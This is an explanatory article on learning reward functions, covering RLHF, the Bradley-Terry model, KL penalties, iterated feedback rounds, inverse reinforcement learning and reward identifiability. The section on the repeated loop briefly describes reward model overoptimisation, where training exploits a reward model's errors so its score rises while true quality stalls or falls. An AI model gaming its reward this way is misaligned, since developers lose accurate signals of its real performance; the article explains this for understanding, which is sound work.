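# Learning reward functions from human demonstrations and preferences, and revising them over repeated rounds

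## How a reward function is learned and revised

Reinforcement learning trains a machine by trial and error. The machine acts, receives a numerical score for the result, and gradually shifts towards actions that score well. Somebody has to supply the rule that produces the score, called the reward function, but for many tasks nobody knows how to write it. Two families of methods estimate it from people instead. Inverse reinforcement learning infers it from recordings of people doing the task. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which OpenAI used to train ChatGPT, infers it from people's judgements about which of two outputs is better. With either method, the machine starts to behave in new ways as training goes on, so its developers usually have to estimate the reward function again.

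### A thermostat's reward

Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains the basic terms using a thermostat that has to keep a room at 70°F. The state is the room temperature, and the action is switching the heater on or off. The reward function assigns a number to each situation, action or response, with higher numbers being better. Here it gives +1 whenever the room is within two degrees of the target and 0 otherwise. The policy is the rule the thermostat uses to choose actions, such as "heater on below 70, off otherwise". At the start of training the policy is random, so the temperature swings wildly. Over many attempts, the choices that led to more reward become more likely, and the thermostat settles on a sensible policy. Training aims to maximize the total reward over time, usually counting distant rewards slightly less than near ones.

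This one-line reward function omits things the household cares about. It gives the maximum reward to a thermostat that clicks the heater on and off every ten seconds, and to one that heats an empty house all January. Neither behavior lowers the reward, so training doesn't discourage them. An engineer could add penalties for fuel use and wear on the switch, but someone would then have to decide how many minutes of comfort one click is worth, and most people couldn't say. For a summary of a news story, or a reply to somebody who is upset, it isn't clear how to even begin writing a rule. Lambert traces RLHF to problems of this kind, where people know what they want when they see it but can't specify it in advance. The true reward is what they want, and any rule that engineers write or estimate only approximates it.

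### Demonstrations and comparisons

A demonstration is a recorded example of a person doing the task. A comparison is a person's judgement of which of two behaviours or responses is better. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) illustrates both with a student who wants help answering a professor's email about a late assignment. The demonstration is a good reply that apologises, explains the delay and gives a new date. The comparison pairs that reply with a worse one ("Just say you were busy and didn't have time") and records that the polite one was judged better.

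Demonstrations are hard to collect because somebody has to do the task well. People often find it much easier to choose between two answers than to write an ideal one, as Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians that shares its title with Lambert's book. Someone who can't write a decent sonnet may still know which of two is better. But a comparison carries less information than a demonstration. It shows only which answer is better, and as Lambert notes, the better answer may still be wrong, just less wrong than the other.

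Inverse reinforcement learning uses demonstrations to estimate a reward function under which the demonstrator's choices are good ones, then trains a policy on that reward function. A policy can also be trained to copy the demonstrations directly, but its small mistakes lead to situations that no demonstration covers, where it makes bigger mistakes. If the estimated reward function is roughly right, it can guide the policy even in situations the demonstrator never met. Zeng and colleagues regard this as the main reason inverse reinforcement learning tends to generalise better than copying.

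### Turning comparisons into numbers

A comparison is a yes or no, and a reward is a number, so some assumption has to connect them. Nearly everyone uses the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It assumes that the chance of preferring A to B is the logistic function of their difference in reward:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

When two responses have equal rewards, the logistic formula gives each a 50 percent chance of being preferred. A reward gap of 1 gives the higher-reward response a 73 percent chance, and a gap of 2 gives it an 88 percent chance. Zeng and colleagues show one way to derive the formula, which assumes that a person perceives each response's reward plus some random error and picks the response with the larger sum. If the errors are independent and follow a standard Gumbel distribution (a lopsided bell curve), the result is exactly the logistic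 formula. That is why *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) can treat the formula as a model of a noisy or unreliable judge.

The formula uses only the difference between two rewards. Rewards of 100 and 99 predict the same choices as rewards of 1 and 0, so no amount of comparison data can determine the overall level. The model also assumes that everyone judges on one shared scale, which is only approximately true of real annotators (people paid to compare or rate outputs).

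The reward model is a trained network that serves as the learned reward function. For text it is usually a language model whose last layer engineers have replaced with one that outputs a single number. They train it by minimising the cross-entropy loss, which for one comparison is

loss = −log P(preferred response beats rejected response)

The loss is small when the reward model gave a high probability to the response the person chose, and large when it gave a low one. Suppose two responses, A and B, both start at reward 0, so the model gives each a 50 percent chance of being preferred. The person prefers A, and the loss is 0.69. The slope of the loss with respect to each reward is equal in size to the probability the model gave to the response the person rejected, here 0.5. A gradient step of size 1 therefore raises A's reward to +0.5 and lowers B's to −0.5. The gap is now 1, so the model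 gives A a 73 percent chance of being preferred, and the loss falls to 0.31.

If a second person also prefers A, the push is only 0.27, because the model already gave A a 73 percent chance, and the prediction rises to 82 percent. If the second person prefers B, the push is 0.73 in the other direction and the prediction for A drops to 39 percent. With many people and small steps, the rewards settle where the prediction matches the share of people who prefer A. If that share is 73 percent, the gap between the rewards ends up at about 1. If everyone prefers A, the gap never settles, because widening it always lowers the loss. This is a reason to be careful about training too long on the same comparisons, and Lambert reports that engineers commonly go through the data only once.

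In this example the two rewards can change independently. A real reward model computes both with one network with shared weights, so the step that raises A's reward also changes the reward of every other response, including responses that nobody has compared. Reward models use a network because this effect lets them learn from some tens of thousands of comparisons how to score an unlimited range of possible text, but it also introduces errors.

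### The language-model pipeline

The standard recipe for training a chat assistant has three stages. Lambert takes the sizes from InstructGPT, the 2022 OpenAI model that established this recipe.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) comes first. Engineers train a model that can only continue text to imitate example responses, by raising the probability it assigns to each next word in the example. InstructGPT used roughly 10,000 examples, mostly written by people. The trained model is a policy, as in the thermostat example. Its state is the prompt and its action is the whole response.

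The SFT model generates several responses to each prompt, annotators compare them, and the engineers fit the reward model to the comparisons as described above. InstructGPT's comparisons covered 33,000 prompts.

In the last stage, the policy writes responses to another 31,000 prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Early systems usually used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which keeps each update small. This problem is simpler than the thermostat's because each response gets a single reward and doesn't affect the next prompt.

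Left to itself this stage would chase the score wherever it led, so engineers add a KL penalty, a charge on the policy for moving away from a reference model, usually the SFT model. The full objective is to maximise

average of r(x, y) − β × KL(policy ‖ reference)

where x is a prompt, y is the policy's response, and β sets the size of the charge. KL stands for Kullback-Leibler divergence. To compute it, take the responses the policy gives, and average the logarithm of how much more likely each one is under the policy than under the reference model. It is zero when the two models behave identically. It gets large when the policy often gives responses that the reference model would hardly ever give.

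Zeng and colleagues derive that, for a single prompt, the best policy gives each response a probability proportional to its probability under the reference model times exp(r/β). Responses A and B from before have rewards of +0.5 and −0.5. If the SFT model gives each of them half the time, the best policy gives A 73 percent of the time when β is 1, 88 percent when β is 0.5, and more than 99.99 percent when β is 0.1.

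The same formula shows how much protection the penalty offers. Suppose the SFT model would write a certain strange response once in a million tries. With β at 1, that response's reward must exceed the usual answer's by about 13.8 before the policy gives the two equally often. With β at 0.1, a lead of 1.4 is enough. So if the penalty is weak, a fairly modest scoring mistake on a kind of response that annotators have almost certainly never compared can make that response dominate the policy's output. A strong penalty prevents this, but it also prevents most of the improvement that training was meant to produce.

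### The repeated loop

The three stages make a single pass. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, describes RLHF in production as an ongoing process instead, in which teams keep updating the comparisons, the test prompts and the reward model. Lambert likewise puts leading assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude at many rounds of training by 2026. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, write the loop out as an algorithm. They use a larger model in place of the annotators. With people put back in, it goes like this:

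1. Start with the SFT model as the current policy.
2. Sample pairs of responses from the current policy on a set of prompts.
3. Ask annotators which response in each pair is better.
4. Combine the new comparisons with whichever older ones are worth keeping.
5. Fit a reward model to the combined set.
6. Choose a starting point for the policy and train it against the reward model, with the KL penalty.
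7. Make the result the current policy and return to step 2.

One trip through steps 2 to 7 is a round.

The process is repeated because of distribution shift, meaning that the data a model learned from differ from the data it has to handle later. In the first round, annotators compared responses from the SFT model. Training then deliberately changes the policy until it writes a different kind of response, and the reward model has to score these new responses without having been trained on any of them. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, show that more comparisons of SFT responses don't solve this. Even with unlimited comparisons, the reward model that fits them best is generally not the one that would best fit the current policy's responses. The two typically coincide only at the first update.

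Their argument relies on the network being unable to match human judgement everywhere, which seems a safe assumption. Similarly, a straight line fitted to a short stretch of a curve is accurate on that stretch but wrong further along, and taking more measurements within the stretch does not move the line.

Training also steers the policy towards some of the reward model's errors. It makes high-scoring responses more likely, including those that score highly only because the reward model overrates them, while responses that the model underrates disappear. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* notes that engineers fit the reward to predict comparisons but then use it to train an agent. This mismatch can lead to overoptimisation, where the reward model's score keeps rising while the true reward stalls or falls.

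New comparisons help because they cover the responses the policy currently produces. If half of those responses show a habit that the reward model overrates, about half the pairs will contain one response with the habit and one without, and annotators can mark the habit down. Collecting new comparisons is slow and expensive, though, and Ackermann and colleagues propose reweighting the old ones instead. If the current policy is three times as likely as the SFT model to write one response in a pair and twice as likely to write the other, that pair counts six times in the loss. This needs no new labels, but the method's guarantee weakens as the policy moves further from the SFT model and the largest weight grows. Reweighting also cannot add kinds of response that are missing from the old data. Lambert thinks comparisons should come from the current model or a closely related one, but admits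 that the need for this is "not well documented".

Inverse reinforcement learning can use a similar loop without annotators. The demonstrations stay fixed, and in every round the current policy's outputs replace the rejected responses. In the version Zeng and colleagues describe, engineers refit the reward function so that it scores the demonstrations above those outputs, retrain the policy, and repeat.

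The loop leaves a lot open, and projects have filled it in differently. Four questions bring out most of the differences.

- Who gives the feedback? It may be the researchers themselves, paid annotators, ordinary users, or a larger model standing in for people. Whatever they like goes into the reward, including things they like for bad reasons.
- How often does it arrive? Some systems collect it continuously during training and others once per round. Lambert describes commercial contracts that deliver comparisons in weekly batches over about six weeks, so the policy may have moved on by the time a batch is ready to use.
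- What old data do the engineers keep? Wolf and colleagues distinguish keeping only the latest comparisons, keeping all of them, and sampling from every round so that the total stays the same size. Keeping everything makes each refit more expensive than the last.
- What does the policy restart from? Going back to the SFT model throws away the previous round's training, bad habits included. Continuing from the latest policy saves the work but keeps the habits, and later rounds may not be able to remove them. Engineers can also average the weights of the two.

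## Taxi drivers and simulated cars: learning a reward from demonstrations

Reinforcement learning starts from a reward function and looks for behaviour that scores well. In 1998 the computer scientist Stuart Russell posed the reverse problem of working out, from a record of how a person or an animal behaves, what reward that behaviour optimises. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018) credits Russell with introducing the field, though *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (2023) traces the problem back to Rudolf Kálmán's 1964 work on control theory.

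Russell hoped the answer would help scientists model humans and animals, whose rewards nobody can write down. He also argued that a reward function carries over to new conditions better than a policy does.

### A simulated highway

In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Abbeel and Ng (2004) used Russell's idea to train a machine. Apprenticeship learning means learning a task from an expert's demonstrations, and their main example was highway driving. Both could drive, but neither felt able to write down how much a safe following distance is worth compared with speed or with making one fewer lane change. In their experience, engineers dealt with this by adjusting the reward by hand until the machine behaved as intended.

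They assumed that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features. A feature is a number that describes the current situation, such as 1 if the car is in the right lane and 0 if it isn't. The features are given and the weights are unknown. For any policy π one can then add up how much of each feature it produces over time:

μ(π) = average of [φ(s₀) + γφ(s₁) + γ²φ(s₂) + …]

Here φ(s₀) is the list of features at the first moment, φ(s₁) is the list at the next, and γ is a number a little below 1 that makes later moments count for less. Abbeel and Ng call μ(π) the policy's feature expectations. The policy's total reward is w·μ(π), the sum of each weight times its feature's total. Two policies with the same feature expectations therefore earn the same reward whatever the weights are. A machine can thus do as well as the expert by matching the expert's feature expectations, which researchers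 call feature matching.

The algorithm gets there in rounds:

1. Start with a random policy and estimate its feature expectations.
2. Find the weights under which the expert beats every policy found so far by the widest possible margin. (The weights, taken as a vector, may have a length of at most 1. Otherwise doubling them would double the margin.)
3. If the margin is smaller than a chosen number ε, stop.
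4. Train a policy by reinforcement learning on those weights.
5. Estimate its feature expectations, add it to the list and return to step 2.

Suppose there are two features, speed and near-collisions, both scaled from 0 to 1. The expert averages 0.9 on speed and 0.1 on near-collisions, while the random policy averages 0.5 and 0.4. The differences are +0.4 and −0.3, and the best weights are proportional to them, at +0.8 for speed and −0.6 for near-collisions. With these weights, the expert scores 0.5 higher than the random policy.

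A policy trained on these weights might average 1.0 on speed and 0.2 on near-collisions. It scores 0.68 against the expert's 0.66, so the first weights no longer put the expert ahead. Weights of about −0.37 on speed and −0.93 on near-collisions now give the expert the widest margin over both policies, though that margin is only 0.13. The weight on speed has turned negative because the latest policy drives faster than the expert. It helps separate the expert from the policies on the list and shouldn't be read as the expert's real view of speed.

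When the algorithm stops, it has produced a list of policies. The designer can pick one, or the machine can choose one at random at the start of each drive, with the odds set so that the average behaviour comes as close as possible to the expert's. Abbeel and Ng prove that this mixture earns within ε of the expert's total reward under the expert's own unknown weights. The algorithm doesn't have to find those weights for the guarantee to hold. This matters because Ng and Russell had shown in 2000 that many reward functions fit the same behaviour. But if the expert cares about something that no feature measures, the machine can fall short by an amount that grows with how much the expert cares about it.

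Abbeel and Ng also give a formula for how many demonstrations are enough even in the worst case. With 15 features, a γ of 0.9 and a permitted shortfall of a tenth of the largest possible total reward, the formula gives about 19,000 demonstrations for 95 percent confidence. On a simulated grid where they knew the true reward and could measure performance, a handful of demonstrations brought the learned policy's performance close to the expert's. Policies that copied the expert's moves needed far more demonstrations or never performed that well.

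In the driving simulator, they tested five driving styles, some deliberately bad, using a single demonstration of each. One of the two researchers drove for two minutes on a highway at a fixed 56 miles per hour, faster than all the other traffic. The car could steer into any of three lanes or leave the road on either side. The 15 features recorded which of these five positions the car was in and its distance from the nearest car in its lane. For each style, they ran the algorithm for 30 rounds and chose a policy by eye.

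| Driving style | Time in collision, demonstrator | Time in collision, learned policy | Learned weight on collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nice: avoid collisions, prefer the right lane | 0% | 0.01% | −0.077 |
| Nasty: hit as many cars as possible | 11.7% | 13.3% | +0.234 |
| Right lane, leaving the road to avoid cars | 0% | 0% | −0.106 |
| Off-road, returning to the right lane to hit cars | 6.0% | 5.7% | +0.108 |
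| Middle lane, ignoring other cars | 6.0% | 5.4% | +0.009 |

The learned policies match the demonstrations well on collisions and less closely elsewhere. The nasty demonstrator spent 47 percent of the time in the middle lane, and the learned policy spent 32 percent. Since this experiment had no true reward, Abbeel and Ng could conclude only that the policies resembled the demonstrations. The learned weights mostly make sense. Collisions got a near-zero weight when the demonstrator ignored other cars and a positive weight when the demonstrator hit them on purpose.

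### Taxi routes in Pittsburgh

Real drivers are less consistent than a researcher acting out a style. They miss turns and take odd detours, and there may be no reward function under which everything they did was the best choice. Matching their feature expectations then takes a mixture of policies, and many different mixtures will do. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proposed a rule for choosing. Among all the probability distributions over routes that match the drivers' feature averages, take the one with the highest entropy, which is the one that spreads probability as evenly as the match allows. That distribution has a simple form:

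P(route) = exp(reward of route) / Z

The reward of a route is again a weighted sum of its features. Z is the sum of exp(reward) over all possible routes, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. Routes with equal rewards are equally likely. If there are only two routes and one's reward is higher by 1, the driver takes it 73 percent of the time, as in the Bradley-Terry model.

This makes the method tolerant of imperfect drivers. A detour whose reward is 2 lower than the better route's still has a 12 percent chance, so one strange trip only slightly worsens the fit of an otherwise good set of weights. The method also compares whole routes, whereas the model behind Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning assigns probabilities turn by turn and can therefore give equally good routes different probabilities. If three equally good routes lead to a destination and two of them share their first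 street, the turn-by-turn model gives the separate route 50 percent and the other two 25 percent each, while the maximum-entropy model gives each of them a third.

To fit the weights, Ziebart and colleagues make the recorded routes as probable as possible. The gradient, which gives the direction in which to move each weight, turns out to be

expert's feature averages − policy's feature averages

With the numbers from before, the expert averages 0.9 on speed and 0.1 on near-collisions, and the policy averages 0.5 and 0.4. With a step size of 0.5, the weight on speed rises by 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 and the weight on near-collisions falls by 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15. The new weights give a new policy, perhaps with averages of 0.7 and 0.25, in which case the next changes are half as large. The weights stop changing when the policy's averages match the expert's. In their experiments, Ziebart and colleagues used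 a variant that multiplies the weights up or down instead of adding to them. When each action has a single known outcome, as on a road map, the fit has no local maximum below the best one, so small steps that improve the fit lead to the best fit.

When outcomes are random, the 2008 method relies on an approximation, and *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) recommends a later version. That version measures only the randomness of the driver's choices, each given what the driver knew at the time, whereas ordinary entropy also includes the randomness of the world.

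The demonstrations came from 25 Yellow Cab drivers in Pittsburgh, whose taxis carried GPS for 12 weeks and covered more than 100,000 miles. Ziebart and colleagues cut the recordings into about 13,000 trips and threw out roughly 30 percent as too short, too circular or too noisy. They trained on a fifth of the rest and kept 7,403 trips for testing. The map had over 300,000 road segments. They described each route with 22 features, including the miles on each type of road and the number of turns of each kind.

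The fitted model's most likely route between the start and end of a test trip shared 78.8 percent of its distance with the route the driver took. Predicting the fastest route gave 72.4 percent. An earlier method that looks for a wide margin, as Abbeel and Ng's does, reached 75.3 percent, and the best turn-by-turn result was 77.7 percent. On a stricter measure, the share of trips where at least 90 percent of the distance matched, the maximum-entropy model scored 53.0 percent, the wide-margin method 46.6 percent and the fastest route 43.1 percent. On both measures the wide-margin method scored closer to the fastest route than to maximum entropy, so the choice of method mattered at least as much as learning a reward at all. These figures measure how well each method predicted the drivers' routes, not how good those routes were.

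Google later tried the idea on the world's road network, with 200 million states and 110 million training routes from users' trips. According to *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps*, the learned reward predicted 49.6 percent of driving routes exactly, compared with 42.8 percent for travel time plus hand-tuned penalties. These figures count only exact matches, so they can't be compared with the Pittsburgh ones. The researchers also developed a new algorithm, whose main advantage was that it trained much faster. In nine test cities it scored 50.3 percent, compared with 50.1 percent for the 2008 method with an equally large reward model.

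### Revising the reward without new feedback

Both methods already revise the reward in rounds by comparing the latest policy's behaviour with the expert's. This addresses one of the problems that the repeated loop in RLHF is meant to solve. If a policy scores well in a way the expert never did, its feature averages move away from the expert's, and the next revision lowers the reward for the features whose averages are too high. Later adversarial versions follow the same pattern, but train a network to tell the expert's behaviour from the policy's.

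The demonstrations are all recorded before the first round, and every update uses the same averages of them, so none of this requires a person to look at the policy.

That is why the rounds can't correct a mistake in the demonstrations. Suppose the expert's average of 0.1 on near-collisions comes from carelessness, and the expert would much rather have had none. If a policy averages 0.02, the update for near-collisions is 0.1 − 0.02 = +0.08. Their weight goes up and the next policy has more of them, even though the safer policy was closer to what the expert wanted.

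Random mistakes do less harm than consistent ones. If drivers prefer the faster of two routes but take the slower one on 12 percent of trips through inattention, the fitted reward still favours the faster route by 2, and a navigation app that always suggests the highest-scoring route will suggest the faster one. But if drivers take the slower route on 88 percent of trips because they wrongly believe the other is closed, the fitted reward favours the slower route by 2, and the app will suggest that route instead. *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* (Brown, Goo and colleagues, 2019) makes the same distinction, saying that maximum-entropy methods cope with occasional errors but still fit a reward that justifies the demonstrations, which ties the result to the demonstrator's performance.

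Demonstrations can correct errors in the map. In the Google study, the map wrongly marked a road in Nottingham as private because it had a gate, which was never closed. Drivers used the road anyway, and the model learned a large positive reward for that stretch, which cancelled the error. The method has no way to correct the drivers' own mistakes, however, and the researchers admit that even after careful filtering their model will learn some rewards that don't reflect what users want. They also took the trips from people who had navigation switched on, so some of the demonstrations presumably show people following the app's earlier suggestions.

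Outperforming the demonstrator requires information from outside the demonstrations. One approach is to limit what the learned reward decides. *TreeIRL* (2025), a planner that the company Motional tested on more than 500 miles of real driving around Las Vegas, first searches for safe trajectories, then uses a learned reward to pick the most human-like one. Engineers can also change the fitted weights. *Learning Side-by-Side Navigation for Personal Mobility Vehicles from Human Drivers* (2026) fits maximum-entropy weights to recordings of vehicles travelling in pairs. The fit is based on single instants, so it misses problems that build up over a run, such as the pair swapping sides or a vehicle spinning in place, and several weights in the final planner differ from the fitted ones.

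Brown and colleagues add a ranking of the demonstrations from worst to best. They train a reward network with the Bradley-Terry loss to give the better demonstration in each pair a higher total reward. The network can then learn what makes some poor attempts better than others and extrapolate beyond the best one. On simulated robots and Atari games, the resulting policies often scored more than twice as high as the best demonstration. In the robot experiments, though, the demonstrations came from partly trained agents and were ranked by the simulator's true scores, so those results don't show how well the method works when people rank the demonstrations and sometimes make mistakes.

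## Why the same behaviour fits many reward functions

The highway and taxi experiments measured how closely the learned behaviour matched the demonstrations. A close match doesn't show that the learned reward was the drivers' own, because other reward functions would have matched just as well. This ambiguity hardly matters for an app that predicts taxi routes, but it matters more if engineers want to use the same reward in another city, or to train a driver far better than the ones they recorded. Researchers use the term identifiability for the question of whether unlimited data of a given kind would determine the reward function, and what ambiguity would remain.

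### Different rewards, same best policy

In the simplest case in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000), the observer knows the person's whole policy and how the environment responds to every action, and can assume that the policy is optimal for the person's reward. The paper works out which reward functions would make that policy optimal. The lecture slides *Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Oh) derive the paper's condition for rewards that depend only on the current state. In every state, the person's action must lead to next states that are worth, on average, at least as much as those reached by any other action. A state's worth is the total discounted reward that the person's policy earns from there on.

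A reward of zero everywhere passes this test for any policy, since every state is then worth 0 and all actions tie. It fits Abbeel and Ng's careful driver and their deliberately bad driver equally well. Less trivial rewards pass too, and multiplying one by a positive number or adding two of them gives another reward that passes. Ng and Russell suggested choosing the reward that best separates the observed policy from worse ones, much as Abbeel and Ng's margin later did. This excludes the zero reward, but it only breaks ties and adds no information about what the person wants.

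A commuter's choice of route shows how different two reward functions that fit the same behaviour can be. The commuter can walk from home straight to work or stop at a café on the way. The episode ends at work, and each step of delay multiplies a reward's value by 0.9.

| Walk | First reward | Change | Second reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home to work | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Home to café | −1 | +9 | 8 |
| Café to work | 10 | −10 | 0 |
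| Café to home | −1 | −10 | −11 |

With the first reward, the café route earns −1 + 0.9 × 10 = 8, and the direct route earns 5. With the second, the café route earns 8 + 0.9 × 0 = 8, and the direct route still earns 5. The commuter stops at the café either way, but under the first reward the commuter puts up with the detour to get a pleasant walk to work, while under the second the commuter enjoys going to the café and doesn't care about the rest of the trip.

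The changes in the table follow a rule called potential shaping:

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here s is the current state, a the action, s′ the next state and γ the discount factor, 0.9. The potential Φ can assign any number to each state, as long as it assigns 0 where the task ends. The café has a potential of 10, and home and work have 0. The commuter loses on leaving the café whatever they gained on entering it, so no route's total changes. If home had a potential too, the totals of all routes from home would shift by the same amount.

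Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved that shaping never changes the best policy, and that it is the only change, apart from multiplying the reward by a positive number, that guarantees this without further assumptions about the environment. If someone adds the 9 for reaching the café but doesn't take anything back on leaving, walking back and forth between home and the café forever earns about 37, more than the 17 for stopping there once and going on to work.

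The margin rule can't distinguish between the two rewards in the table, because both put the café route ahead by 3. Assuming that the commuter sometimes picks a worse route removes only some of the ambiguity. *Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2021) points out that a constant reward can't explain every behaviour under a maximum-entropy model. A commuter with a zero reward would pick routes at random, so a steady preference for the café route rules that reward out. The ambiguity from potential shaping remains, because shaping doesn't change the reward differences between routes.

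### When the way of planning is also unknown

Everything so far assumes that the observer knows how the commuter turns wants into actions. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) drops that assumption. It describes a person by a pair (p, R), where R is the reward function and p is the planner, the process that turns a reward function into a policy. The planner includes all of the person's skill, biases and confusions. A pair fits if p(R) equals the observed policy.

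The commuter who goes to the café every morning may have reward R and plan well. A person with reward −R, who hates everything R values, would do the same if they always picked the worst available plan by their own reward. So would someone whose planner ignores rewards and always outputs the café route, in which case the reward could be anything. These pairs of reward and planner all predict the same action in every state, so observing more mornings can't separate them.

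Caution offers limited protection against this uncertainty. Armstrong and Mindermann apply an earlier theorem to show that, whatever policy a machine follows, its shortfall under some reward function compatible with the observations is at least half the largest shortfall possible.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring the simplest explanation of behaviour does not identify the right reward function. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward. Adding one short instruction, "apply the planner to the reward", turns a program for any fitting pair into a program for the observed policy, so no pair can be much simpler than the policy itself. The planner that ignores rewards is almost as simple as the policy, because its program is the policy plus an instruction to disregard the input. Flipping the signs of a planner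 and its reward also takes very little code, so (−p, −R) is about as simple as (p, R).

The pair that most people would consider right is probably longer, because it has to specify how irrational the person is in each situation. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of the person would have to quantify each such bias. The policy alone doesn't determine their sizes, and people disagree about what counts as a mistake.

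Armstrong and Mindermann offer this last step as a conjecture. Their argument also assumes a reasonably ordinary programming language, since one could invent a language in which the right pair is a single character. The sign flip assumes only that negation takes little code, and it is enough to show that simplicity cannot distinguish what a person wants from the opposite.

In practice, nobody thinks the commuter is trying to have the worst possible morning. People infer each other's motives all the time and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share "normative assumptions" about which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational, and that they can't have learned these from observing behaviour alone. Inverse reinforcement learning has always included such an assumption. Ng and Russell assumed that the person plans perfectly, and Ziebart and colleagues assumed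 that mistakes are rarer when they lose more reward. Armstrong and Mindermann's result is best read as a proof that engineers can't do without such an assumption.

### Learning how people go wrong

*On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a graduate student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline. An observer who treats the student as rational apart from random slips can't tell that the student underestimated the work. Someone who knows that people generally underestimate how long tasks take can correct for it. But biases vary, and correcting for the wrong one can mislead. An observer who instead blames short-sightedness may infer that the student enjoys writing through the night.

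Shah and colleagues tried to learn the demonstrator's bias from data. They simulated twelve demonstrators on small grids with a few rewarded squares. Some were short-sighted, overconfident or easily tempted by nearby rewards, and half also made random errors. A neural network, used as the planner, predicted a demonstrator's moves from a map and a reward function. One version trained the planner on 7,000 tasks with known rewards, then used it to infer the rewards in 1,000 others. Another version, which had no known rewards, started with a network trained to imitate a perfect planner, then adjusted the planner and its reward estimates together.

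They scored each inferred reward by planning with it and measuring how much of the maximum true reward the plan earned.

| Method | Average share of maximum reward |
|---|---|
| Assume a perfect planner | 67.0% |
| Assume a noisily rational planner | 79.7% |
| Learn the planner from tasks with known rewards | 89.5% |
| Start from a perfect planner and adjust | 86.4% |
| Learn planner and rewards together from nothing | 2.6% |

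The result in the last row is roughly what we would expect from Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem. The version in that row predicted behaviour better than the others did. It predicted a perfect demonstrator's moves on new grids 72 percent of the time, compared with 64 percent for the version that started from a perfect planner. But the rewards it inferred were nearly useless, and equally so for all twelve demonstrators. The network seems to have learned to predict the moves while making little use of the reward.

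The successes also have limits. For a perfect demonstrator, an exact planning algorithm recovered 98.1 percent, while the learned planners managed about 87. Shah and colleagues conclude that the network's imprecision hurt performance more than learning the bias helped it. Both successful versions also assume that a person has the same biases in every task, and it isn't obvious where to find thousands of real tasks in which someone's true reward is already known.

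In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) used tiny simulated problems, where they could compute exactly how probable each candidate reward was. Treating a biased person as noisily rational sometimes gave worse results than ignoring the behaviour. For instance, a short-sighted person walks to a small reward nearby because a larger one lies beyond their planning horizon. An observer who assumes long-range planning concludes that the small reward is worth nearly as much as the large one. In many cases, modelling the right type of bias was enough, even at the wrong strength.

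They also found that a biased person can reveal more about their reward than a rational one, but only if the observer models the bias correctly. Seven of the eight biases they tried had this effect when set to their most informative strength. In a simulated merging task with four possible rewards, a far-sighted driver merged in much the same way whatever the reward was, so the observer gave the true reward a typical probability of 25 percent, no better than a guess. The most short-sighted driver tried to overtake off the road when the reward put enough weight on speed, and that probability rose to 50 percent.

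### What each kind of data leaves open

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) classifies ambiguity instead of giving single examples of it. For each kind of data, the paper groups together the reward functions that would produce exactly the same data, so a learner could not tell them apart even with unlimited data. It assumes that the learner has the right model of the person.

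| Unlimited data of this kind | What it leaves open |
|---|---|
| A perfect planner's policy, with every best action in every state | Any change that keeps the same best actions |
| A noisily rational planner's policy | Potential shaping, and moving reward between the possible outcomes of an action |
| Noisy comparisons of whole runs | Potential shaping with the same potential at every starting state |
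| Noisy comparisons of clips of any length | Nothing |
| Error-free comparisons of clips of any length | Always the scale, and in some environments almost everything except the order |

Every row also leaves open the reward for events that can't happen in the environment. The result in the fourth row depends on comparing clips of different lengths, including empty ones. Annotators who compare two finished responses don't do this, so the earlier point that comparisons never fix the overall level of reward still applies to their comparisons.

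A judge who sometimes makes mistakes can reveal more about the rewards than one who never does. Suppose three recorded drives, A, B and C, have true rewards of 0, 1 and 5. An error-free judge always prefers C to B and B to A, and would do the same if the rewards were 0, 1 and 1.5. A judge who follows the Bradley-Terry model prefers B to A 73 percent of the time and C to B 98 percent of the time, and the gaps between the rewards can be calculated from those percentages. The gaps matter when outcomes are uncertain. An even chance of A or C is better than a certain B with the first set of rewards (2.5 against 1) but worse with the second (0.75 against 1).

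This works only if errors become rarer as the gap widens, at the rate the formula requires. A judge who knows the order perfectly but presses the wrong button one time in ten picks the better drive 90 percent of the time in every pair. The fitted model then places B exactly halfway between A and C, wherever it really belongs, because the spacing reflects the judge's error rate. Disagreement between annotators can also distort the spacing. Skalse and colleagues warn that their result relies heavily on the exact form of the noise and on unlimited data. Large gaps are hard to measure even when the formula is right, since the better drive is chosen 98.2 percent of the time at a gap of 4 and 99.3 percent at a gap of 5.

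### How wrong the model of the person can be

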